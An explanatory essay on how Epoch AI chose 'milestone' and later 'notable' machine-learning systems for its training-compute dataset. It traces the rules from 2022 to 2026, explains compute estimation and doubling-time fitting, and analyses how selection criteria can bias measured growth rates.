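# Epoch's 2022 selection rules for "milestone" machine-learning systems

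## Why a dataset of AI systems needs selection rules

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence and publishes the trends it finds. It became known for a paper slightly older than the organisation, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how fast the computing power used to train AI systems had grown since 1952. They used 123 "milestone" systems, chosen for reasons such as heavy citation, an advance on the best earlier results, historical importance or a notable deployment. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both use the same measure, training compute, to set thresholds above which stricter rules apply, and policymakers have used Epoch's database as a reference.

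A growth rate calculated from such a dataset describes the systems in it. If the team had used a different selection rule, the dataset would have included other systems, and the growth rate might have been different.

### Training compute and FLOP

A machine-learning system gets its abilities through training, in which a computer runs examples through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a system's final training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations a chip performs in a second.) Developers often train a system several times to find good settings, but papers seldom report those trial runs, so Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run.

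Many papers do not give the total either, and someone has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out two ways to do so. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × passes over the data

A forward pass is one trip of one example through the model. The factor of 3 is there because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. The other way starts from the hardware:

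training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

Epoch took both methods from OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and Compute*, which applies them to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of one third, that makes about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations instead gives 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations per step × 3, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷. The two results rarely need to agree this closely, since OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

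Both methods need facts that developers often leave out. In Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the paper, the team reported that authors often omitted the hardware or the training time. The team often had to guess the chip from the year of publication, and it often assumed a utilisation of 10%. For missing chip speeds, Epoch recommends the average from papers of the same year that met its inclusion criteria, so the choice of systems affects even some individual estimates. Estimation is harder when companies keep their training details secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its current documentation, has a "speculative" grade for figures that could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, and gives GPT-4 as an example.

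Collecting the data also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find a paper, read it and do the calculation for each entry. The team called it "infeasible" to gather the data for every machine-learning system since 1950, which seems right. It also couldn't have drawn a random sample, because there is no complete list of machine-learning systems to draw from. It therefore had to choose systems by some rule and fit the trend to those.

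### From a scatter of points to a doubling time

Training compute has risen from around 10⁴ FLOP in the 1950s to beyond 10²³ by 2022. On an ordinary scale every system before the last few years would lie flat along the bottom of the chart. Researchers therefore take the base-10 logarithm, so that each step of one is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line:

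log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope in OOMs per year. The usual fit, least squares, picks the values that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where *t* is the date of each system, *y* its log compute, and the barred letters are averages over the sample. Because of the factor (t − t̄), a system near the beginning or end of the period pulls harder on the slope than one in the middle. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount, say a utilisation figure that is too low throughout, shifts the line up or down and leaves the slope alone.

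Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year, and it has doubled once its logarithm has risen by log₁₀(2), about 0.301. Hence:

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.6 OOMs a year means growth by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, each year, and a doubling time of 3.61 / 0.6, or 6.0 months. Over five years, the line climbs three OOMs, a factor of 1,000, which is very nearly ten doublings. A slope printed as 0.6 may have been rounded from anything between 0.55 and 0.65, which gives a doubling time between 6.6 and 5.6 months. Rounding alone can therefore make a published slope and a published doubling time look slightly inconsistent.

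Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate ranges for their slopes. They resampled the systems in their dataset 1,000 times, multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, and refitted the line each time. The spread of the results reflects errors in the compute estimates and random variation in which systems are drawn. Because the bootstrap draws only from systems already in the dataset, a narrow range is not evidence that the selection was sound.

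### The samples before 2022

The earlier growth rates come from three small studies. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the first, a 2018 OpenAI post. Girish Sastry and colleagues extended its analysis to earlier years in a 2019 addendum, and Lyzhov (2021) extended it to later years in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The formula above gives the slopes and yearly factors below.

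| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Slope (OOMs per year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5× |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2019 | 10 older papers | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 0.15 | 1.4× |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 7 added to OpenAI's | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years | below 0.15 | below 1.4× |

OpenAI stated its selection rule in the caption of its chart. The results had to be "relatively well known", they had to have "used a lot of compute for their time", and their authors had to have published enough information for an estimate. The compute condition is unusual because it selects systems by the quantity whose growth the study measures. It suited Amodei and Hernandez, who wanted the trend in the largest training runs and described their result that way. Their doubling time of 3.4 months is therefore not an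 estimate for AI systems in general, or even for important ones. (The post at first gave 3.5 months, the figure that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.)

Their appendix lists six noteworthy results that the rule excluded from the quantitative analysis because they used modest amounts of compute. One is the Transformer, the 2017 design that later language models are based on. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10²⁰ FLOP). Google's neural translation system, which the chart included, took an estimated 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times as much for the same kind of task. Four of the six (the Transformer, the word-embedding method Word2Vec, generative adversarial networks and an early attention-based translator) later appeared in the 2022 dataset, which did not require high compute.

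OpenAI does not seem to have followed its own condition strictly. Its chart includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet used a year earlier. If OpenAI included DQN in the fit, it made the line steeper, as any point far below the trend near the start of a series would. With only 15 systems, one such choice can noticeably change the slope.

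For the years before 2012, Sastry and colleagues collected what they called "older headline results", starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers in the addendum, although OpenAI's chart has eleven labels for the period. Either count gives about one system every five years. The estimates are also rougher, with a target accuracy of one order of magnitude, but over five decades a tenfold error at one end changes the slope only a little. The thin data are therefore probably enough to support the finding of a two-year doubling, which is close to Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip.

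Lyzhov's post considers only the largest training runs. It adds estimates for recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and reports less than one doubling in the size of these runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, a developer would have needed by 2021 a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The table's figures of seven models and "more than two years" come from the summary by Sevilla and colleagues, though less than one doubling in three years implies a doubling time of more than three years. They also give the argument's central comparison, that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system and the largest run of 2017. A comparison of record-holders depends heavily on which system holds the early record, and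 AlphaGo Zero used an extraordinary amount of compute for its year.

So by 2021 a reader could find a doubling time of 3.4 months or of more than two years for nearly adjacent periods. Growth may really have slowed, but the samples were tiny, and nobody had assembled one large enough to distinguish a change in the field from a change in which systems were chosen.

### The parameter-count dataset and the start of Epoch

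When Jaime Sevilla was a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, he was surprised to find no one analysing trends in machine learning systematically, he told Henshall (2024) in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. He and Pablo Villalobos began reading papers in their spare time and recording figures from them, starting with parameter counts. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a 2021 post asking for help with the project, Sevilla conceded that parameter count was hardly the most important measure of a system but called it "particularly easy to estimate". A commenter objected that some models use only a small share of their parameters on any one input, and that a chart of operations would compare systems more fairly.

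In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, with 139 systems dating back to 1952. Girish Sastry, of the OpenAI addendum, had advised them at the beginning. The 2022 rules developed directly from their test for inclusion, a "subjective" criterion of notability informed by more than 1,000 citations, outside recognition such as a paper-of-the-year award, and historical importance, meaning that later work cited the paper as seminal. Unlike OpenAI, they did not require systems to be large, but when a paper presented several versions of a model, they recorded either the main one or the largest.

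The three authors acknowledged that their selection favoured academic publications over commercial systems, papers in English, recent work, and the fields of vision, language and games. They had also tended to include papers with readily available parameter counts, particularly those on large models built to test how large a model can be, and systems they personally found interesting or impressive. Of the 139 systems, 114 date from 2000 or later and 25 from the first half-century. The authors judged growth by eye and made no claims based on regression. They reported a doubling every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, and much faster growth in language models after that. These estimates are imprecise, and for the faster period they gave a doubling time of four to eight months in one place and three to five in another.

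Extending the work from parameters to compute required more people. In July 2021 Sevilla used an online forum to invite volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and record the information in a spreadsheet. The resulting dataset, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, credits nine people: Sevilla, Villalobos, Cerón, Matthew Burtell, Lennart Heim, Amogh Nanjajjar, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. Six of them wrote the February 2022 paper. Henshall writes that the group had documented "the critical inputs of every significant AI model ever created", which overstates its coverage. The dataset held 123 systems, and the group needed selection rules to decide which systems were significant.

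Epoch did not yet exist when the compute paper came out, so its six authors listed their universities and institutes on the title page: Aberdeen, the Centre for the Governance of AI, St Andrews, MIT, Tübingen and the Complutense University of Madrid. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the project to a volunteer group in 2021, while Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* puts the founding in April 2022. At a retreat that April, the volunteers decided to become an organisation and chose its name. The public launch followed in June with Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, which names seven founders, the paper's six authors and the software engineer Edu Roldán, and lists the compute paper among their earlier work. "Epoch's 2022 rules" is therefore a convenient label for rules that a group of volunteers wrote roughly two months before Epoch was founded. The same six authors first listed Epoch as their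 affiliation in July 2022, in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which describes the systems in their curated dataset as "notable".

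## The 2022 rules and how they became the notable-model criteria

Sevilla and colleagues set out their selection rules in three sentences of the 2022 paper's Appendix A. The rules form a test with two stages. Every system had to meet all three necessary criteria:

- an explicit learning component
- experimental results
- an advance on the state of the art, the best performance achieved on a task up to that date

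It also had to meet at least one of four notability criteria:

- more than 1,000 citations
- historical importance
- an important advance on the state of the art
- deployment in a notable context

The team used the term "milestone systems" for those that met the rules. The learning requirement excludes programs such as a chess engine that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring formula. The requirement for experimental results excludes designs that nobody trained, which would have no training compute to record anyway.

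Only one of the seven conditions contains a number, the 1,000-citation threshold, which the team took from its 2021 parameter dataset. The team did not define how important an advance had to be or which contexts were notable, and in its list of limitations it calls the notability criteria "fairly subjective". It also writes that it chose systems "mainly" from papers that met the criteria, so a few may have been included without meeting them. An unwritten condition was that a system needed a compute estimate to appear in the trend, so a system could meet every written criterion and still be missing if its developers published too little for an estimate.

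### An advance on the state of the art, counted twice

It is odd that an advance on the state of the art appears in both stages. As a logical formula, the test is:

milestone = learning AND results AND advance AND (citations OR history OR important advance OR deployment)

Without the word "important", every system that passed the first stage would also pass the second, and the other three notability criteria would have no effect. The second stage therefore depends on the difference between an advance and an important advance, which the team did not define.

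Read literally, the first stage excludes any system that did not beat the best earlier results, however influential it later became. The team does not seem to have applied it that way. Its dataset includes agents that play hide-and-seek, which the team describes as a relatively novel domain, so there was probably no established record for them to beat.

Sevilla and colleagues worded the condition more loosely in their web summary of the paper, requiring only that a paper have "a goal of pushing the existing state-of-the-art". Under this wording, the first stage concerns what the developers were trying to do and the second concerns how well they succeeded, which removes most of the tension. The looser wording is probably closer to what the team did in practice.

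The summary also regroups the rules under three headings. "Clear importance" covers major historical influence, a significant improvement on the state of the art, or more than 1,000 citations. "Relevance" covers experimental results, a key machine-learning component and the goal just mentioned. Under "Uniqueness", which is not in Appendix A, the team left out a paper if a more influential one described the same system. This stops a single training run from counting twice, but it does not merge related systems. The dataset has separate entries for several versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

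The summary omits deployment. This omission would matter only for a system that was in important use but had few citations, had no historical influence and made no significant improvement. Neither text gives an example of such a system.

### Recent systems and the places the team searched

Citations take years to accumulate, and historical importance takes longer to become clear. The team therefore made what the appendix calls "a subjective selection" of systems from 2020 onward. The web summary describes the same exception for papers from "the last year or two", which could be very influential before gathering many citations.

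In February 2022, a fixed starting date and a moving window gave nearly the same result. A fixed date makes the exception cover more of the dataset every year, whereas under a moving window a 2020 paper would by now be back under the ordinary test. The team did not say which it meant, or who made the judgements and how.

The team looked for candidate systems in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most cited papers of top conferences and Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and benchmark results. It also took suggestions from individuals and, with permission, incorporated data from three other projects: Akronomicon, a leaderboard of large-scale models; AI Tracker, which recorded what modern models could do; and Computer Progress, which recorded performance and training compute on common benchmarks. These sources had already narrowed the field,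 since the leaderboard covered only large models and literature reviews included only work their writers thought worth mentioning. The team therefore applied its written criteria to systems that had already attracted some attention.

### AlexNet and GPT-3 under the test

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, clearly meets the criteria. It is a neural network, so it has a learning component. Its developers reported results on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and won the September 2012 competition with them. This satisfies the remaining first-stage requirements, which are experimental results and an advance on the state of the art. AlexNet passes the second stage because it beat earlier techniques by a wide margin and because many accounts date the deep-learning revolution from it. Either reason would be enough without checking its citation count.

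Even here, calling the advance important takes some judgement, because the size of an improvement can't settle the question alone. In arguing that deep learning began around 2010, Sevilla and colleagues point out that drastic improvements over previous results are not rare in machine learning. They name other systems that had made large gains on handwritten digits, language and traffic signs by early 2012.

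GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so it fell under the exception, but it would probably have qualified under the ordinary rules too. It clearly passes the first stage, since it is a trained model with reported results and the team describes it as state of the art. By February 2022 it had had 21 months to gather citations. It was early to judge its historical importance, but OpenAI was already selling access to it, which is a reasonable case of notable deployment.

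PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that appeared in April 2021, is a harder case. The compute paper came out ten months later, too soon to judge the model's historical importance or to infer much about its eventual influence from citations. The team included it, but an outsider could not have predicted that from the written rules. The exception matters most for systems like this one, which are not famous enough to put their inclusion beyond dispute.

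### From milestone systems to notable models

The database quickly outgrew the paper. It had more than 700 notable systems when Epoch AI announced an expanded version that included GPT-4, and more than 800 by the time Epoch AI launched a central page for its data, in June 2024 according to its changelog. Many of these systems had no compute estimate, so the totals aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figure of 123.

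The main record of the early changes to the rules is Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a manual for contributors and users. Its last logged edit was in February 2024. Training cost had become a criterion by October 2024, when Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* mentioned "high training costs" among the reasons for notability. The spring 2025 wording comes from a source outside Epoch AI, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds and reproduces the criteria because its forecast depends on them. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's online documentation as of June 2026.

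| Date | Conditions for entry | Notability criteria (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Learning component, experimental results, advance on the state of the art, and one notability criterion | Over 1,000 citations; historical importance; important state-of-the-art advance; deployment in a notable context. Subjective choice from 2020 onward |
| October 2023 | — | Epoch renames the field "Inclusion criteria" to "Notability criteria" |
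| Early 2024 | Reliable documentation, mandatory fields complete, learning component | State-of-the-art improvement on a recognised benchmark; over 1,000 citations; historical relevance; significant use |
| By October 2024 | — | High training cost added |
| April 2025 | — | Over 1,000 citations; training cost over $1 million; over one million monthly active users; state-of-the-art performance; "indisputable historical significance" |
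| June 2026 | Reliable documentation, learning component, actual training | Over 5,000 citations; training cost over $1 million or 1% of the costliest model's, whichever is greater; over one million monthly active users; state-of-the-art performance; equivalent historical significance; staff discretion |

The renaming on 4 October 2023 reflects the largest structural change. In 2022 a system had to be notable to be in the dataset. By 2024 a system could be in the database without the notable label, and the guide allows for entries that meet "zero, one, or multiple" criteria. Entry became almost mechanical, since a system's name and publication date are the only mandatory fields that a person has to fill in. The change also ended the double role of the state of the art, which became just one of the ways to be notable.

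Models not labeled notable can come from Epoch's other research. The overview of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), as the database is now called, mentions work on algorithmic progress and AI for biology. A researcher who distrusts the notability criteria can therefore fit a trend to a different subset, which the 2022 dataset did not allow, though Epoch's guide still recommended the notable subset.

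"Significant use" replaced "deployed in a notable context," and by April 2025 it had a threshold of one million monthly active users. The threshold makes the criterion much easier to check, provided that the developer publishes its user count, but it also narrows the meaning. A diagnostic system used in a few hundred hospitals could have qualified under the 2022 wording but would fall far short of a million users.

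### Cost, benchmarks and staff discretion

The cost criterion does some of the work of the old exception for recent systems, because a training run has a cost on the day it ends. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. The June 2026 rule is:

cost threshold = the greater of $1 million and 1% × (cost of the most expensive model to date)

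With AlphaGo Zero as the most expensive model, 1% is $350,000, so the $1 million floor applies and GPT-3 is notable immediately, with no need for anyone to guess at its influence. (The threshold is in 2023 dollars, but inflation does not change the outcome here.)

The 1% part sets the threshold once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million. That had happened by September 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the public page for the database, put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the most expensive model cost $300 million, the threshold would be $3 million. This keeps the criterion from admitting every moderately expensive model as budgets grow.

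But the phrase "to date" is ambiguous. If it means the date of the model's own release, GPT-3 stays notable on cost forever. If it means today, GPT-3 stops qualifying on cost once a model costs more than $460 million. Cost estimates are also uncertain, and they usually depend on the same facts about hardware and training time as compute estimates do. Because cost rises with compute, the criterion selects systems partly by compute, the quantity whose growth Epoch measures, as OpenAI's condition did in 2018.

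For the state of the art, Epoch AI now asks for good reason to believe that a model was the best in existence "for a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a result on a recognised benchmark, which must have at least one of the following:

- 100 or more citations
- 10 or more submissions in total, from three or more research groups
- a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, with the benchmark as a key result

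These tests make it harder for developers to invent a benchmark, come first on it and claim notability. They don't measure the size of the improvement, so a narrow win on a recognised benchmark now counts, and Epoch no longer has to decide what makes an advance important, as it did in 2022. It must still judge whether the task is of genuine interest, and whether to accept other evidence where no benchmark exists. For example, Epoch accepts GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, because its developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database, although that database is not a standalone benchmark.

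Historical significance is still a matter of opinion, but Epoch now lists what can support it: citations in later notable models, discussion in reviews or textbooks, or other clear identification of a result as influential. It also states that a model can qualify without having advanced the state of the art, and notes that many neural-network breakthroughs did worse than rival techniques at the time. A literal reading of the 2022 rules would have excluded those systems.

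The last criterion in the June 2026 list lets staff mark a model as notable if it fits none of the other categories but is just as notable. Epoch's example is a model on the "Pareto frontier" of cost-efficiency for an important task, where no other model performs better at the same cost or less. Such a model may not hold any performance record. The team's judgement applied to systems of a certain age in 2022 and now applies to systems of any age, though only as an addition to the other criteria.

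When a developer releases a family of models in several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. The 2024 guide used a field to mark the smaller models in a family for exclusion from statistical analysis, so that one architecture would not be counted many times. Both rules go further than the 2022 uniqueness rule, which covered only two papers about one system.

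### Accepted and rejected models

The June 2026 documentation includes four example decisions:

| Candidate | Decision | Epoch's reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a paper on DQN, the Atari-playing system | Accepted | Well-documented learned model, over 5,000 citations, advanced the state of the art in autonomous gameplay |
| Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator | Accepted | No paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and it was indisputably significant as a very early neural system that could learn |
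| *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* | Rejected | Historically significant, but entirely theoretical, with no trained model |
| *Scaling scaling laws with board games* | Rejected | Few citations, small models and no attempt at state-of-the-art results |

The second and third candidates both concern early neural learning machines and are historically significant, but only the calculator was a machine that someone had built and trained. Its acceptance also shows that Epoch no longer needs a paper to work from, whereas the 2022 team said it had chosen its systems from papers.

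The last decision doesn't fit the surrounding text, because *Scaling scaling laws with board games* fails only on notability and under the current structure should still be in the database, without the notable label. The table is probably older than the rules. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, and for those, being notable and being included amounted to the same thing. The reason given for the calculator, that it was "indisputably" significant, also echoes the April 2025 wording.

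A model that meets the criteria may still be missing from the database, because someone has to notice it first. Epoch now monitors news coverage, benchmarks and releases from leading laboratories, and runs an automated web search for new models each week. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones may take months. For the years before 2010, it relies on textbooks and reviews and has not searched systematically. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward.

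### When 1,000 citations became 5,000

None of the three entries in Epoch's changelog, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, mentions the citation threshold. Other sources place the change from 1,000 to 5,000 citations between 24 April 2025, when Kumar and Manning's paper still gave the lower figure, and 13 June 2026, the date of a model count in the documentation that gives the higher one. The 1% rule and staff discretion seem to date from the same period, since neither is in Kumar and Manning's list. The July 2025 rewrite, which extended the documentation to all models, would have been a natural occasion for all three changes, but there is no direct evidence that they were made then.

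Epoch did not update its main data page to reflect the change. The page still gave 1,000 citations in July and late November 2026. It also has two conflicting answers about notability, only one of which includes a cost criterion. The more detailed documentation is probably the better guide to current practice, but most visitors see the main data page.

A higher threshold makes some sense because citation counts only go up, so more and more old papers would cross a fixed threshold of 1,000. In 2024 Epoch updated the counts by script every month, so a system could become notable years after publication without any change in the rules. The source of the counts also matters for papers near the threshold, because Epoch uses Semantic Scholar where it can and Google Scholar otherwise, and their counts may differ.

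Users of the data describe it by different versions of the rules. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, gives the 1,000-citation threshold and the subjective criteria for newer models, much as the 2022 rules did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists state-of-the-art advances, historical significance and high citation rates, as does the header of Epoch's retired spreadsheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022). Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, updated in November 2026, includes all five of the April 2025 criteria but gives the citation criterion only as "highly cited", which is true under either threshold.

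## How selection rules can distort a growth rate

Raising a citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 removes systems from a dataset but may not change the growth rate. The effect depends on how much more compute the selected systems use than systems in general, and on whether that difference stays the same over the years.

The gap, as the term is used below, is the average log compute of the selected systems minus the average log compute of all systems from the same time. If selected systems typically use ten times as much compute as the rest of the field, the gap is 1 OOM. A constant gap raises the trend line and leaves its slope alone. A changing gap alters the slope:

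slope for selected systems = slope for all systems + yearly change in the gap

This is exact if the growth and the gap both follow straight lines, and approximate otherwise.

### An invented example

Suppose the compute of all machine-learning systems grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, a doubling time of 7.2 months. A researcher studies ten years of this growth but records only the systems that pass some rule.

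| Gap in year 0 | Gap in year 10 | Measured slope (OOMs per year) | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 OOM | 0.5 | 7.2 months |
| 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | 0.6 | 6.0 months |
| 1 OOM | 0 OOMs | 0.4 | 9.0 months |

In the second and third rows, the researcher gets the wrong growth rate for the field even though every compute estimate is correct. Collecting more systems under the same rule would not help.

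The same change in the gap affects the slope less over a longer period. Over fifty years, a change of 1 OOM in the gap moves the slope by only 0.02 OOM per year. But growth before 2010 was slow, so even that would change the 21.3-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for those years to about 19 months if the slope rose, or 24 if it fell.

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because that would require compute figures for unrecorded systems. For most of the criteria, one can only infer which way the gap probably moved.

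### How each criterion could change the gap

The slow build-up of citations affects small models more than large ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast of the number of notable models, notes that a small model may have to wait for citations or users before it qualifies, while the largest models generally qualify at once through their cost and often their performance. The most recent years therefore lack some of the smaller systems that will eventually count as notable, which makes recent growth look too fast. The error for any given year shrinks as citations come in, but the newest years in the data are always affected.

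The 2022 paper avoided the wait by choosing systems from 2020 onward subjectively. That could have had much the same effect if the team noticed large models more readily than small ones. For example, if systems were spread evenly over ten years with a true slope of 0.6 OOMs per year, and those chosen from the last two years ran half an OOM too high, the fitted slope would rise by about 0.05. The doubling time would fall from 6.0 to 5.6 months.

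State-of-the-art results tend to need more compute than ordinary ones. This gap probably widened during the 2010s, as companies began to spend far more on training and compute became more important to setting records. A widening gap would make the estimated growth rate too high, whereas a constant one, of say five times, would not affect it. Records on narrow benchmarks, which small specialised models can still set, would counteract this effect.

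The direction of the distortion is hard to guess for old papers. Textbooks and reviews, Epoch's main sources for the years before 2010, tend to include a system because of its idea, which may have needed very little compute. If so, the gap was small in the early decades and larger later, and the long-run trend is too steep. On the other hand, the early projects that left good records may have been the well-funded ones with access to the best computers. The pre-2010 estimate is based on only 19 systems, so a few such cases could affect it.

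A cost threshold selects partly on compute itself, and its effect on the measured growth rate depends on whether systems can also qualify in other ways. Suppose a fixed compute threshold is the only rule, and that log compute in any year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. At first the threshold is 2 OOMs above the average system, and the systems that pass are on average 2.4 OOMs above it. If the field grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, the average system reaches the threshold after four years, and those that pass are then on average only 0.8 OOMs above it. The field has grown by 2 OOMs, but the average of the selected systems has risen by only about 0.4. The measured doubling time would be nearly three years instead of 7.2 months.

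Under Epoch's rules, cost is only one of several ways to qualify, which can reverse the distortion that a cost threshold would cause on its own. AlexNet and its contemporaries cost far less than $1 million, so the cost criterion adds almost no models to the early years but adds expensive ones to the later years. This widens the gap between the early and later years and steepens the trend line, unless the expensive models would have qualified anyway.

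A rule that compares each system with its contemporaries is less likely to distort the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues excluded five of their 123 systems for using unusually little compute for their time, often because the systems came from new domains such as poker or the card game Hanabi. Such a rule removes roughly the same part of the distribution in every period, so it should mostly affect the height of the trend line rather than its slope.

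### The team's own account in Appendix H

In Appendix H, on the 2022 paper's limitations, Sevilla and colleagues consider what would happen with a larger dataset, for example one of 1,000 systems. They expected the extra systems to come disproportionately from less-cited papers, which tend to report experiments that use less compute. They argued that adding such papers uniformly across the eras would lower the intercept and leave the doubling time unchanged. This is the constant-gap case, and it also requires an assumption they don't state, that the difference in compute between more-cited and less-cited papers is the same in every era.

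Epoch did not expect the additional low-budget systems to be spread evenly over time, because obscure papers from recent decades are easier to find than obscure papers from the 1960s. The additions would therefore cluster near the end of the pre-2010 period, flatten the trend line and make the doubling time "slightly longer". The direction is right, and "slightly" is probably right too. If the additions left average training compute unchanged in 1952 and lowered it by half an order of magnitude in 2010, with a steady change in between, the doubling time would rise from 21.3 to about 22.4 months.

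For recent years they expected the opposite, because the largest models seemed to have a longer doubling time than the others, so adding more small experiments would shorten the average. This assumes that compute for the missing small experiments grew as fast as it did for the smaller systems already in the dataset. But those systems had also been selected for importance, and the compute budgets of little-cited academic papers may well have grown more slowly. In that case, adding them would lengthen the average doubling time.

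The same reasoning seems to lie behind a more puzzling statement. The team writes that subjectively notable models are more likely to be "large and recent", and that including a higher proportion of them makes its estimate of doubling times "higher". A higher doubling time means slower growth, but a rule that favours large models mainly in recent years should make measured growth faster, because it widens the size gap between older and newer models.

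The paper's regressions give examples of both. They compare all systems with a sample that excludes "large-scale" models, the team's name for systems with exceptionally high compute for their time. These models first appeared in late 2015.

| Period | Doubling time, all systems | Doubling time without large-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
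| 2016 to 2022 | 6.7 months | 5.9 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |

In the period that ends in 2017, all the large-scale models fall in the last two and a half years. They pull up the end of the line, and including them shortens the doubling time. From 2016 to 2022 they are present from the start and grow more slowly than the rest, so including them lengthens it. Over the whole period the two effects happen to cancel. The team's statement therefore fits the years after 2016, but not every period it studied. (The 95% ranges overlap a good deal. For the first period they are 2.8 to 6.2 months with the large-scale models and 3.2 to 7.8 without.)

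A selection rule that favours recent models, regardless of size, does not systematically change the fitted slope if growth is steady, but it gives the newer rate more weight in the fit if growth has changed.

The team also considered language in Appendix H, and thought that collecting papers in English was not too large a problem because most research, and "almost certainly" most research on notable models, appears in English. This argument is a little circular, because the people who decided which models were notable read mainly English sources. But omitting papers in other languages affects the growth rate only if the systems they describe used different amounts of compute and those systems' share of the field changed. This is more of a concern now than in 2022 because Chinese developers are producing more.

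The bias towards academic publications is more serious. It arises because companies publish less about closed commercial systems. If the systems with the most compute increasingly go unreported, measured growth will be slower than actual growth. The team lists undisclosed large models among the possible reasons why growth in large-scale models appeared to slow after 2016.

### How much of the field the database covers

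Epoch's May 2025 forecast gives the best indication of how many models the notability criteria leave out. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of those also had a specific compute estimate. A count based on those 84 would miss about three quarters of the known models above that level.

Most of the missing models are well below the frontier. Grok-3, which xAI had released that February, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a thousand times the 10²³ threshold, and models that use that much compute are nearly always notable. This is good evidence that notable models use more compute than others, but it covers only one date, so it cannot show whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

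The forecast contains one piece of indirect evidence on whether the excluded models have fallen further behind. For each year from 2010 to 2024, the researchers compared the compute of notable models with that of the largest training run. They found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution, although it varied so much from year to year that using the 2010 or 2017 distribution could change a predicted model count by a factor of two. The lack of a clear trend is mildly reassuring, but it can't settle the question because the distribution doesn't include the excluded models.

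Missing compute estimates reduce the sample again. Of 70 notable base models from 2023 (models with their own training run, not modified versions of an existing model), 44 had an estimate. Since 2010, the yearly number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year and the number with estimates by 18%, so the share with an estimate has roughly doubled. These rates can't both continue for long. Epoch AI extrapolates to 155 notable base models in 2030, 140 of them with estimates, and about two years later the number with estimates would exceed the total.

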